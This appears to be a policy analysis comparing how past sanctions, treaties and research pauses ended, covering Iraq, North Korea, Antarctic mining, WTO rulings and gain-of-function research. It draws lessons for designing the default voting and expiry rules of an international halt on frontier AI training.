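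The Council reviewed the sanctions every 60 days, but the reviews changed little. France and Russia encouraged Iraq's campaign to have the sanctions lifted, while the United States came to want a new government in Baghdad. In November 1997 President Clinton said that the sanctions would be there "until the end of time" or as long as Saddam Hussein lasted. Iraq then had much less reason to cooperate with inspectors, because disarming might not end the sanctions.

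Ordinary Iraqis suffered most of the harm from the sanctions. A panel set up by the Council reported in the United Nations' *Report of the second panel* (1999) that income per person had fallen from $3,416 in 1984 to less than $1,036 in 1998, and that the average food supply had dropped from 3,120 kilocalories a day to 1,093 by 1994–95. The panel concluded that Iraqis would not be suffering such deprivation without the Council's prolonged measures and the effects of the war (quoted in Human Rights Watch 2000). In March 2000 Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, told the Council that it was in danger of losing "the propaganda war" over who was to blame, if it had not already lost it (United Nations 2000).

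The fall in income was real, but the most shocking figure in the debate, a rough tripling of deaths among children under five between 1989 and 1997, was false. The panel had reported this figure and judged its data generally reliable. Dyson and Cetorelli (2017) found that surveys since 2003 show no unusually high child mortality in the sanctions years, and that Iraq's government had manipulated the earlier survey data. Under a standing AI halt, companies that wanted to resume would likewise gain from exaggerating the cures and growth lost to the halt, and council members would find those claims hard to check.

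The UN Security Council could agree to soften its sanctions on Iraq but not to end them. In 1995 it offered to let Iraq sell some oil to pay for food and medicine, and Iraq took a year to accept. In 1998 the Council raised the limit on sales from $2 billion to $5.2 billion every 180 days. Food supplies recovered to about 2,030 kilocalories per person a day, still short of the target of 2,300. But any member of the sanctions committee could put an import contract on hold, and by 2002 holds, mostly American, had stopped contracts worth about $5 billion. That May the Council reversed the rule, letting civilian goods through unless they were on a list of items with possible military uses.

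Enforcement weakened in the meantime. Iraq sold oil illegally through Jordan, Turkey and Syria, and a UN inquiry led by Paul Volcker later estimated that it earned about $11 billion from smuggling. Several governments let flights to Baghdad resume in 2000 without asking the Council's permission. The sanctions had not changed in law, but fewer governments were willing to give up trade to enforce them.

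The trade sanctions on Iraq ended only after the American-led invasion of March 2003. The United States and Russia then briefly swapped positions. The United States wanted to lift the sanctions at once, while Russia, which had pressed for years to ease them, argued that inspectors first had to certify that Iraq had disarmed. On 22 May the Council lifted the trade sanctions by 14–0, with Syria not taking part, according to UN News' *Security Council approves interim arrangements, UN role in Iraq, lifts sanctions*. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1483 (2003)* kept the ban on selling arms to Iraq.

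American inspectors later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq had therefore probably met the chemical weapons part of the main condition for lifting the export ban for most of the time the ban was in force. Nobody outside Iraq could be sure, because it had destroyed the weapons without witnesses and then obstructed inspectors. A government that wants an AI halt lifted would likewise need to prove what its companies are not doing, and may have secrets that make it reluctant to admit inspectors.

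### Time limits, and vetoes at renewal

The Iraq sanctions changed how the Council wrote later ones. In May 2000 the Council banned arms sales to Ethiopia and Eritrea, then at war, for one year. Arms Control Today reported that the two countries agreed on a ceasefire that June and a peace agreement in December. The embargo ended in May 2001 with a statement by the Council's president, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks the arms trade. Had the embargo followed the Iraq model, a permanent member could have used a reverse veto to keep it in place.

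Boon (2014), in *Terminating Security Council Sanctions*, traces the argument that followed. The United States and Britain feared that an end date would weaken the pressure, because a target might do much less than the Council demanded and wait for the sanctions to lapse. China, France and Russia replied that the Council could always extend them. A working group debated the question from 2001 to 2003 and failed to agree. Twelve-month terms became the most common choice for sanctions in civil wars, while sanctions on terrorism and the spread of weapons tended to have no end date. A January 2002 resolution on al-Qaeda and the Taliban promised a review after 12 months at which the Council would either let the measures continue or "improve" them, but did not mention ending them.

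An end date doesn't guarantee that sanctions will end, because the Security Council can renew them. It renewed its sanctions on Liberia in December 2013, ten years after the peace agreement they supported, although most observers thought the sanctions had achieved their purpose. Boon notes that the Council had come to use them to influence how Liberia was governed. Renewal was easy because no permanent member objected strongly enough to block it. The sanctions ended in 2016.

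When a permanent member did object, its veto at renewal was enough to end the sanctions. The Council had frozen the assets and restricted the travel of people who obstructed a 2015 peace agreement in Mali, eight of them by 2023, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russian Veto Puts Rights in Mali at Risk* (2023). Mali's military government wanted the sanctions to end. On 30 August 2023 the Council voted on two drafts that would each have extended them for another year. The French and Emirati draft would also have kept the panel of experts that reported on the country, while the Russian draft would have abolished it.

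The United Nations' *Veto by Russian Federation Results in Security Council’s Failure* records votes on two drafts that would have continued the sanctions. The first got 13 votes, but Russia vetoed it and China abstained. Only Russia voted for the second, Japan voted against it, and the other 13 members abstained. The sanctions lapsed, although 14 of the 15 members had voted for one of the drafts.

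Russia made the kind of take-it-or-leave-it offer that had worked for Oregon's school officials, and warned that there would be "no coming back" to the subject if the Council refused. The other members refused anyway. The American representative argued that sanctions would be ineffective without the panel, so the offer had little value to the other members. Accepting it would also have shown Russia that it could remove a panel this way, and other panels were due for renewal.

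The UN Security Council has imposed sanctions on North Korea since 2006 with no end date, but the panel of experts that tracked violations needed renewal every year. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal, which had 13 votes in favor, with China abstaining. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*, South Korea's representative said Russia had asked for a one-year end date on the whole sanctions regime in return for renewing the panel. That end date would have let Russia end the sanctions themselves by vetoing their renewal a year later.

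The panel closed on 30 April, but states still have to apply the sanctions (Davenport 2024, *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*). The sanctions stay in force until a vote lifts them, whereas the panel needed a vote to continue. The American representative said that the panel had begun reporting on Russia's own violations. Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team that October, though it lacks the authority of a UN body. Drafters of a standing AI halt could easily repeat this mistake by giving the halt no end date but funding its inspectors for two years at a time. A member that wanted to cheat could then leave the halt in place and vote against funding the inspectors.

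For Iran, the Council tried another design, called snapback, under which old sanctions return unless members vote to keep them lifted.

### The Antarctic mining ban

In 1988 governments finished a convention that would have allowed mining in Antarctica under strict controls. Australia and France refused to ratify it the next year, which was enough to keep it from taking effect. Negotiators then wrote an environmental protocol to the Antarctic Treaty, signed in Madrid in 1991 and in force since January 1998. It prohibits all activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research.

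The ban on mining in Antarctica has no end date, though people often say it expires in 2048. In that year it becomes slightly easier to change. Until then, an amendment needs the agreement of every consultative party, meaning every country with a vote on how to run Antarctica. There were 26 of them in 1991, and there are 29 now. From January 2048, any of them can call a review conference, which can adopt an amendment by a majority of the parties if that majority includes three-quarters of the original 26. The amendment then takes effect only if three-quarters of the current consultative parties ratify it, including all of the original 26. The ban also cannot be lifted until a binding system is in place for deciding whether and how to allow mining.

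Each of the 26 could therefore still block a change after 2048. The United States would not accept that without a way to leave, so the protocol includes one. If a conference adopts an amendment that has not taken effect within three years, any party may give notice and leave two years later. The earliest departure by this route would be around 2053. To use it, a government that wants to mine must first persuade at least 20 of the original 26 to back an amendment.

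No party has asked to change the Antarctic mining ban. That is weak evidence for the design, because the ban has required states to give up almost nothing. Nobody was mining in Antarctica, the ice is kilometres thick in places, and the same minerals are cheaper to dig elsewhere. The ban will face a real test only if extraction becomes profitable. Russian ships have surveyed the seabed for oil and gas, which Russia describes as scientific research, so the ban's research exemption may come under strain, as the one for whaling did.

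An AI halt would do well to copy the Antarctic mining ban's rule that the ban can end only when an agreed system for regulating mining is ready. Under that rule, a successful vote to lift the ban would not leave mining unregulated. New START and the other expired arms treaties could lapse without a replacement.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, for example by making a virus spread more easily, so that scientists can study how it might become dangerous. In 2011 two laboratories reported that they had made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, but it lasted a year.

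In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories had a series of accidents, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax. That October, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It asked researchers already funded for such work to pause it voluntarily. The pause had no end date and was to last until the government adopted a policy for judging such experiments.

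A consulting firm then assessed the risks and benefits, and an advisory board of scientists and security experts made recommendations in May 2016. In January 2017 the White House described the review that a funding agency would need before it could resume funding. The health department adopted such a review that December, and its research arm, the National Institutes of Health, ended the pause the same day. From then on, a panel had to review any proposal likely to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen before the department funded it.

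The pause had stopped 21 projects, and officials had exempted ten of them before it ended, including some they judged important for public health. Exemptions probably made a three-year pause easier to bear. They also let the agency that paid for the research decide what was safe enough.

Critics of the new review complained that the panel worked in secret, and it reviewed only a handful of projects in its first years. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause on dangerous gain-of-function research until his science office wrote a replacement policy, which was due within 120 days. The deadline passed without one. Ending such a halt depends on officials who have other work to do, and a standing default puts no pressure on them to finish the policy.

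The American government could start and end this pause alone, so it never faced a deadlock. The pause also covered only federal money, so private and foreign laboratories could continue. An AI halt would have neither advantage, because several governments would have to accept the same review process and trust one another to run it.

### Why some bans hold

| Measure | Who bears the cost | Ways out | Who can end it | Result |
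|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling ban | a few whaling countries | objection, reservation, research permits, leaving | three-quarters of votes cast | in force, with small catches outside it |
| Iraq sanctions | Iraqis and their trading partners | none in law | nine votes and no veto | eroded, then lifted after an invasion |
| North Korea sanctions | North Koreans and their trading partners | none in law | nine votes and no veto | in force, without the UN panel |
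| Antarctic mining ban | almost nobody so far | none before about 2053 | every consultative party until 2048 | in force, hardly tested |
| Gain-of-function pause | a few research groups | exemptions | the US government | lifted after three years |

Standing bans last most easily when the members who keep them in force lose little by doing so. Australia had closed its last whaling station by 1978 and Britain had given up whaling in the 1960s, so both could vote for zero catches every year without giving up any whaling of their own. Most governments have no company training frontier models, so an AI council would have many members in a similar position. They could outvote the United States and China for years. But an AI halt could hardly survive if either country left, even though the whaling ban could survive without Japan.

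Easy exits seem to have helped the whaling ban. Norway could hunt without breaking the convention, so it had less reason to fight the rule or wreck the Commission, and whales still benefited because each country's catch was small. The Iraq sanctions gave Jordan and Turkey no lawful way to keep their trade, so they traded unlawfully or obtained the Council's tolerance. Exemptions are much riskier under an AI halt. A country that kills 500 whales does about a twentieth of the harm of one that kills 10,000, but a single laboratory with permission to train might cause the disaster the halt is meant to prevent. A research exemption would also need a tighter definition than the whaling convention's, perhaps with a cap on compute, because laboratories could otherwise label frontier training runs "safety research".

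Written conditions for lifting a ban help less than they appear to, because they work only if the people judging them are willing to accept that they have been met. The permanent members of the Security Council each read Iraq's list of conditions differently. The whaling clause provided for a review, but when scientists produced a method for setting safe catches, members also asked for an inspection system. By then some members opposed all whaling and would probably have found another objection.

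To end the gain-of-function pause, officials only had to show that a review process existed, not that the research was safe. This is much easier to verify, and it avoids the problem Finke found with conditions about the danger itself. An AI halt could end the same way, once members had a working system for inspecting and approving each large training run. Governments eager to resume might accept a weak system, as critics think happened in 2017. Members could guard against this by first trying the system on models below the cap, where a mistake would do less harm.

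## Rules that reverse or soften the default

The whaling ban and the Antarctic mining ban differ in much more than their voting rules, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the default. Institutions that switched the default while keeping nearly the same members give better evidence. Governments made such a switch for ship safety rules in 1974, for trade rulings in 1995 and for Russia's frozen reserves in December 2025.

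### Trade rulings

From 1948, a government that had signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) could complain that another was breaking its rules. A panel of experts heard the case and wrote a report, which took effect only if every government, including the loser, agreed to adopt it. When the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced GATT in January 1995, its members kept the unanimity threshold but reversed the default, so a report now takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it.

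Losing countries often chose not to block reports under the old rule. Governments adopted around three-quarters of all GATT reports, probably because a country that lost one case expected to win others and wanted the system to work. Blocking became a bigger problem in the 1980s and early 1990s. The European Community blocked a report against its banana import rules in 1993 and another in 1994. In 1997 it lost a third banana case under the new rule and could not block the report.

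No losing government has ever persuaded the winner to join in rejecting a WTO report, so members have adopted every report that came up for a decision. According to a WTO negotiating document, they had adopted 89 reports by June 2003, and 77 of those found at least one violation. Under GATT, the losing government could have blocked each of those 77. The document also lists 295 complaints in eight and a half years, about as many as GATT received in 47 years. Some of the increase came from extending the rules to services and patents, but a government also has more reason to complain if the other side can't veto the result.

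A losing party can still refuse to comply after a ruling is adopted. In the dispute over bananas, the United States imposed retaliatory tariffs in 1999, and the last settlement came only in 2009.

Governments were nervous about giving up the veto. Hudec explains in *New WTO Dispute Settlement Procedure* that they limited their commitment by scheduling a review of the whole procedure after four years. They were then supposed to decide whether to continue, change or end it. The review finished in 1999 without a decision, and the procedure stayed in force because it had no expiry date.

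The UN Security Council built a similar reversal, called snapback, into its 2015 endorsement of the Iran nuclear deal. If a participant reported a serious Iranian breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China refuse to recognise them.

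### How the loser's veto came back

WTO members reversed the default for rulings but still need consensus for almost everything else, including changing a trade rule or appointing an appeal judge. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) points out that consensus favours the status quo, and that members may be unable to respond when they disagree with the judges' reading of the rules. A government that disliked a ruling could therefore neither block it nor change the rule behind it.

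Defending countries had reason to dislike the WTO's dispute system because they usually lost. *With Major Reforms Needed to WTO Rules and Procedures*, by Public Citizen, an American consumer group that opposes much of what the WTO does, counts 222 wins for the complaining side and 22 for the defending side. The United States lost 71 of the 79 cases against it. American officials came to believe that the appeal judges were making new law, and from 2017 they blocked every appointment to the appeals body. In December 2019 the body fell below the three judges it needs to hear a case.

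A government that loses a WTO dispute can now appeal to the Appellate Body, which can't hear the appeal, and members can't adopt the report while the appeal is open. Governments have done this more than 20 times. The European Union, China and others have agreed to send appeals to arbitrators instead, but the agreement binds only those who joined. The WTO's formal default hasn't changed since 1995, but a loser willing to file such an appeal can again block a report, as it could under GATT.

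Suppose an AI council's halt stands unless 10 members vote to lift it, but appointing the chief inspector takes consensus. A member without the votes to end the halt could still weaken it by blocking appointments and leaving the post empty, much as Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel monitoring sanctions on North Korea while the sanctions stayed in force. Drafters could prevent this by letting an inspector stay in office until members choose a successor.

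### Safety rules for ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, oversees the Safety of Life at Sea convention (SOLAS). Under the 1960 version, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the parties had formally accepted it. According to the IMO, this kind of requirement led to long delays. Governments adopted six sets of SOLAS amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none had enough acceptances by 1974. Hardly anyone opposed them, but accepting an amendment often meant taking it through a national parliament that was busy with other business.

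In 1974 governments wrote a new convention. It contained the amendments agreed so far and a new procedure called tacit acceptance, according to the UN Atlas of the Oceans' *SOLAS Convention*. A technical amendment now takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties, or a group of parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object beforehand.

The IMO still uses the old rule for its own founding convention, so the old and new rules can be compared within one organisation. i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* gives the dates for a 1993 amendment to that convention that enlarged the IMO's governing council, and i-law also lists the dates for SOLAS.

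| Change | Takes effect | Adopted | In force | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO founding convention | once two-thirds accept | November 1993 | November 2002 | 9 years |
| SOLAS | unless enough parties object | May 2016 | January 2020 | 3 years 7 months |
| SOLAS | unless enough parties object | June 2017 | January 2020 | 2 years 6 months |
| SOLAS | unless enough parties object | May 2018 | January 2020 | 1 year 7 months |

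Even the SOLAS waits overstate the delay, because the IMO now groups most amendments so that shipowners face new rules every four years, which is why all three sets share a date. The comparison isn't perfect, since enlarging a council is more political than changing a rule about fire doors. But the gap between nine years and two or three is large, and it's hard to see what other than the default would explain most of it.

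Tacit acceptance suits an AI halt that needs regular adjustment. Better algorithms weaken a compute cap every year, so a technical committee could propose a lower cap, which would take effect in six months unless six of 15 members objected. Members could still stop a bad proposal, but not by delaying.

The weak point is that members can exempt themselves by objecting. Under SOLAS, a technical amendment that takes effect doesn't bind the parties that objected to it, according to the treaty text in i-law. Norway's objection to the whaling ban worked in the same way. In shipping the exemption is worth little, because ports can detain foreign ships that fall below the standard. Ports have no such power over AI laboratories, though countries that supply their chips might have some.

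### Russia's reserves in the European Union

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the European Union froze about €210 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, most of them at Euroclear, a Belgian securities depository. The freeze was an ordinary EU sanction, so all 27 governments had to renew it every six months, and any one of them could end it by refusing. In January 2025 Hungary held up the renewal of the sanctions until it got an assurance about energy supplies.

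*Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600*, adopted on 12 December 2025, prohibits any transfer of these reserves and has no expiry date. It is based on Article 122(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers measures "appropriate to the economic situation" and requires only a qualified majority of at least 15 governments representing 65 percent of the EU's population. Kreilinger (2025), in *Article 122 TFEU*, calls this a legal workaround that deprived members such as Hungary and Slovakia of their veto.

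Before December 2025, one government could end the freeze, but now 13 governments can keep it in force against the other 14. Even a qualified majority can't end it until the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes doing so, which means the Commission can also keep the freeze in force by itself. Because this switch changed the voting threshold as well as the default, it is weaker evidence about the default alone than the WTO's switch.

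Hungary and Slovakia voted against the regulation, and Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, called it unlawful. Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta accepted it but, according to Kreilinger, put on record that it should not become a precedent for avoiding unanimity in foreign policy. Legal scholars objected more sharply in Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025), arguing that the freeze is foreign policy presented as economics and exceeds the EU's powers. Belgium also had financial worries. Fortune (2025) reported that Russia's central bank had sued Euroclear in Moscow, and that Euroclear had around €17 billion in Russia.

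The Russian central bank also went to the EU's General Court, in case T-150/26 (Global Sanctions, *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets*, 2026). The bank argues that the regulation needed unanimity and violates its property rights, its immunity as a state institution and its access to justice. On 6 October 2026 the Russian legal news agency RAPSI reported that the court had let 12 governments join the case on the Council's side. Hungary also brought an action, listed in the Austrian Parliament's *Case C-186/26 (Hungary v. Council)* (2026).

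Neither case has led to a known ruling on the freeze. A judgment of 9 September 2026 concerned Hungary's objection to being excluded from a vote on sending profits from the frozen reserves to Ukraine's armed forces (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). The judges dismissed that case because the decision belonged to foreign policy, which they mostly can't review, according to hromadske's *EU court dismisses Hungary's challenge to Russian asset proceeds for Ukraine*. They can probably review the freeze, because the Council called it an economic measure.

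Hungary changed government after its election in April 2026, so nobody will know whether Orbán would have ended the freeze under the old rule. Kreilinger also warns that governments that lost their veto here may use their remaining vetoes on other decisions that need unanimity, as the United States did when it blocked the appointment of WTO judges. If an AI council converted an expiring halt into a standing one over the objections of two members, it should expect those two to obstruct its other decisions.

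### Extension unless someone objects

Japan and South Korea exchange military intelligence under a 2016 agreement that renews automatically every November unless one of them gives 90 days' notice. In August 2019, during a trade dispute, South Korea gave notice. The United States pressed it to reconsider, and on 22 November, hours before the agreement would have ended, South Korea suspended the notice. If both governments had needed to sign a renewal that autumn, the agreement might well have lapsed.

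On an AI council, the secretariat would ask for objections some months before each term ended, and the halt would continue for another term unless enough members objected. How this rule works in practice depends mostly on how many objections are needed. If one is enough, any member can block renewal. If 10 of 15 members must object, the halt is in effect a standing halt that members can lift only on certain dates.

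With a requirement of six objections, the rule differs from an ordinary 10-vote renewal only in that members who abstain or stay away help the halt continue instead of helping it lapse. Governments that want to end the halt have to object by name, which some would rather avoid. The drawback is that a halt could run for years after most members had stopped caring about it, even though the end date was meant to make them reconsider.

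### The North American trade agreement

The USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, took effect on 1 July 2020 with a term of 16 years. The three governments review it after six years. If all three confirm that they want to continue, a new 16-year term begins. If any of them declines, the agreement stays in force for the ten years it has left, and they meet every year to reconsider extending it.

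The first USMCA review was on 1 July 2026. Mexico had said in advance that it would ask for the extension, and its economy minister, Marcelo Ebrard, reassured businesses that "your worst-case scenario is that it continues for 10 years" (Xinhua, *Mexico to formally seek 16-year USMCA extension*, 2026). The United States declined, but its trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said it would keep talking to Mexico and Canada about the agreement's "shortcomings" and US trade deficits (Lawder, *US declines to extend North American trade deal*, 2026). The USMCA therefore expires in 2036 unless the three countries agree otherwise.

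The USMCA did not lapse on 2 July. It gives negotiators ten more years and several American elections, whereas New START's end date left them no time after a change of government. If an AI halt used the USMCA's terms, and each yearly review from year 6 to year 15 had a 30 percent chance of success, all ten reviews would fail about 3 percent of the time, assuming they were independent. The real figure would be well above 3 percent, because the government that refuses in one year is usually still in office the next. A single renewal vote with the same odds would fail 70 percent of the time.

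A government also loses very little by refusing, and it can refuse again every year while it asks for concessions. The United States is doing roughly that, with bilateral talks with Mexico scheduled for the same month as the review. The long default also doesn't stop a member from ignoring the agreement while it lasts. By November 2026 the United States was charging a 50 percent tariff on about $20 billion of Canadian goods, according to *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review* (Mendoza, 2026). Any party can also leave on six months' notice, so an AI halt with a ten-year run-off and the same exit clause would guarantee only six months.

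### A cap that moves by a fixed step

Under a fallback rule, a failed vote leads to limits agreed in advance that are looser than a full halt. Budgets often work like this. If the EU fails to adopt its annual budget in time, it can generally spend one-twelfth of the previous year's amount each month until it does.

Suppose an AI halt caps training runs at 10^26 operations, and the largest run any company could afford is 64 times as big. The council votes every two years, and setting a new cap takes 10 of 15 votes. At the first vote, eight members want to keep the cap and seven want to drop it, so the vote fails. If the default is no cap, a company could start a run of 6.4 × 10^27 operations the next day. If the default is an unchanged cap, the limit stays at 10^26. If the default doubles the cap, the limit becomes 2 × 10^26.

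The table gives the largest permitted run as a multiple of today's cap. The last column also assumes that algorithms become twice as efficient every two years, so after six years the same compute does eight times as much work.

| Default after a failed vote | After one failed vote | After three failed votes | After three, counting better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 64 | 64 | 512 |
| Cap unchanged | 1 | 1 | 8 |
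| Cap doubled | 2 | 8 | 64 |

Under an unchanged cap, laboratories could train a system eight times as strong after six years. On these numbers, the fallback would have to halve the cap after each failed vote to hold capability steady. Drafters should therefore decide whether they want to hold compute or capability constant before they choose between raising and lowering the cap.

A default that loosens the cap after a failed vote can lead to a stricter cap than a default that leaves it unchanged. Suppose any loosening needs the consent of the sixth most cautious member, who wants the cap doubled, while the member proposing a new cap wants it 32 times higher, and everyone measures distance in doublings. If the cap stays put after a failed vote, the sixth member will accept anything up to four times today's cap, so the proposer asks for four. If the cap doubles after a failed vote, the sixth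 member already has what it wants and rejects anything looser, so the cap only doubles. If a failed vote leaves no cap, the members needed to restore some limit would probably accept the proposer's 32, for the reason Romer and Rosenthal gave about school budgets.

That advantage fades if votes keep failing. The proposer can block every compromise, and the cap doubles each time, reaching 32 times its original level after five failed votes over ten years. Limiting the number of automatic doublings would help. For instance, the cap could double twice and then stay fixed until members agree.

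Whether a middle default is worth having depends on how the danger grows as the cap rises. The earlier figures were a 20 percent chance that resuming is unsafe, a loss of 50 from wrongly removing every limit and a loss of 5 from wrongly keeping the cap. If both losses change by equal amounts with each of the six doublings, the expected loss is 4 for an unchanged cap, 5 for a doubled cap and 10 for no cap, and a middle option is never the best. But if the danger grows with the square of the number of doublings, the first doubling adds little danger, and the doubled cap has the lowest expected loss of the three, at about 3.6.

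Members who think a model slightly above the cap would behave much like today's models would favour the second assumption. If the dangerous level is equally likely to lie at any of the doublings, the first assumption is closer to the truth, and the council should choose one of the pure defaults. Nobody yet has the evidence to settle which assumption is right.

Some drafters would make the fallback unpleasant in the hope that members will reach a deal to avoid it. The US Congress tried this in 2011. If a committee failed to find at least $1.2 trillion in savings over ten years, automatic cuts would hit both the military spending that Republicans wanted to protect and the domestic programmes that Democrats wanted to protect. The committee failed that November, and the cuts began in March 2013. A fallback should be acceptable to members, because it may take effect.

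### Defaults that depend on conditions

The EU's asset freeze has no end date and lasts until three conditions are met. Russia must stop its war, pay Ukraine enough reparations to rebuild without harming the EU's economy, and "objectively" cease to pose a serious economic risk to the EU. The Commission has to review the freeze by 31 December 2026 and every 12 months afterwards.

The regulation requires the Council to amend it to wind the freeze down, on a proposal from the Commission, even though the words "shall cease to apply" suggest that the freeze ends automatically once Russia meets the three conditions. If Russia claimed to have met them and the Commission disagreed, the freeze would presumably continue. The end of a war is fairly easy to observe, though a ceasefire can leave room for argument. Whether a country still poses a serious economic risk is a judgment, and the Commission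 both makes that judgment and decides whether to propose ending the freeze.

An AI council could set a condition that decides the outcome only when a vote fails. Suppose inspectors have to report, three months before each vote, what share of the world's advanced chips they can account for. If the share is at least 95 percent and the vote deadlocks, the cap doubles. If the share is lower, the cap stays. Members who want to resume would then have a reason to help the inspectors, whereas under a plain expiring halt they would have a reason to withhold information from them.

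Counting chips avoids Finke's problem with conditions that try to capture the danger itself, but only by measuring something else. Inspectors could find every chip in the world without anyone learning how to control the next model. The condition also gives governments a reason to bully the inspectors or hide chips from the total they count against, since either could loosen the cap. The rule also needs its own default, which should be that the cap stays if the inspectors don't report in time. Otherwise, a member could loosen it by obstructing the report.

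### Short emergency extensions

A country that decides to leave the European Union has two years to negotiate the terms, after which its membership ends with or without a deal. The period can be extended only if the departing country and all the other members agree. Britain was due to leave on 29 March 2019 but had no deal that its Parliament would pass. Britain and the other members moved the deadline to 12 April, then to 31 October, and then to 31 January 2020, when Britain left with a deal.

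Those extensions prevented an exit that few of the governments wanted. Any of the 27 others could have refused, but they agreed because a few more months commit a government to very little. But each extension also reduced the pressure on the negotiators. The US Congress extended Section 702 twice in the same way in April 2026, and a third attempt failed in June.

An AI treaty could let a simple majority extend an expiring halt by 90 days when a renewal vote fails. If renewal needed 10 of 15 votes and only eight members were in favour, those eight could still extend the halt, giving negotiators three months to find two more votes or a compromise. An extension that also needed 10 votes would often fail along with the renewal.

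The treaty would also have to limit how often eight members can extend the halt by 90 days. Otherwise they could keep it going indefinitely without ever reaching the 10-vote threshold. If the limit were two, the extensions would add six months, after which the halt would again be due to expire. Companies might use those months to prepare for training, so the extension should also cover any ban on preparations.

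### No ending without notice or a successor

An expiring AI halt could borrow the successor rule from the Antarctic mining ban by staying in force past its end date until members had an agreed inspection system for large training runs.

Anyone who prefers the old regime can keep it by delaying the new one. The EU's partnership agreement with African, Caribbean and Pacific countries was due to end in February 2020. The parties kept extending it because its replacement wasn't ready, and the replacement began to apply only in January 2024, partly because Hungary had held up the signing. If approving the inspection system takes 10 votes, six cautious members can turn an expiring halt into a standing one without voting on the halt. Drafters could reduce this problem by setting a final date, say three years after the halt was due to end, when a simple default system takes effect if members haven't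 agreed on a better one.

A minimum notice period requires less of the council. After a failed renewal, the halt would continue for another 12 months and then end, regardless of what members had agreed. Everyone would know the end date, and governments could use the year to pass their own limits or negotiate new terms.

Companies could also use the year's notice to prepare, as the American military did before the INF Treaty ended. The notice helps governments bargain only if inspectors keep their access and the AI treaty's limits on preparation last until the final day. Otherwise, it mostly helps companies get ready.

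## Which default AI halt proposals choose, and what follows from it

People who propose AI halts usually say when the halt should end, but rarely what should happen if members can't agree that the time has come, so readers often have to infer the default from the wording.

### What the proposals ask for

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter set a minimum length but no end date, and it named nobody to decide whether six months had been enough. A laboratory that wanted to resume in month seven and a critic who wanted it to wait could both have cited the letter. The laboratories never agreed to the pause, so nobody had to settle the question.

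In October 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, as Scher and colleagues recount. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. This halt would stand until both conditions were met, but the signatories didn't name anyone to judge either one. If 70 percent of the relevant scientists thought that developers could build superintelligence safely, governments might disagree about whether that was a consensus, and the ban would continue while they did.

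Scher and colleagues wrote a draft treaty to show how such a ban could work. It would last indefinitely, prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. The treaty would have forbidden training runs of a size developers were already using in 2025, including those for DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24.

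A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but only with a certification that it couldn't build dangerous AI afterwards. A government that wanted to leave in order to train larger models could never get one. The ABM Treaty was much easier to leave, because the departing government judged its own reasons. But a government determined to leave might stop cooperating with the inspectors.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. It has not become law. A statutory ban stands until Congress repeals it, unless its text sets an end date.

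*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, sets out four options for limits that the US government could impose on its own companies. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers with existing models. The project treats the pause as a stopgap until rules that allow training are ready. It gives no end date, so the pause would presumably continue if officials never finished those rules, as happened with the replacement policy for gain-of-function research.

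The project's other options limit training without stopping it. Companies might have to reserve 70 percent of their compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish. They might be allowed to use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Or outside assessors might estimate the risk each company creates, and the government would cap it.

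Amodei proposes a much shorter wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes the proposal, under which a company would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days" before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future models. The wait would end by itself unless a qualified agency lengthened it.

| Proposal | What ends the halt or limit | Who decides | If nobody agrees |
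|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | at least six months | nobody named | unclear |
| October 2025 statement | scientific consensus and public support | nobody named | stands |
| Scher and colleagues | superintelligence can be built safely | council of the US and China | stands |
| Finke | five years, or seven with an extension | the parties | probably lapses |
| AI Futures Project, pause option | rules that allow training are ready | US government | stands |
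| Amodei's waiting period | 60 to 90 days for each new model | an agency can extend it | lapses |

### If the members agree on nothing

Of these authors, only Finke describes what members would do at the end of a fixed term. The agreement "should end after 5 years", and in that time a new organisation would draft conditions for raising the cap. If the parties can't agree on those conditions by then, they "may agree to extend the agreement by another 2 years, or terminate it".

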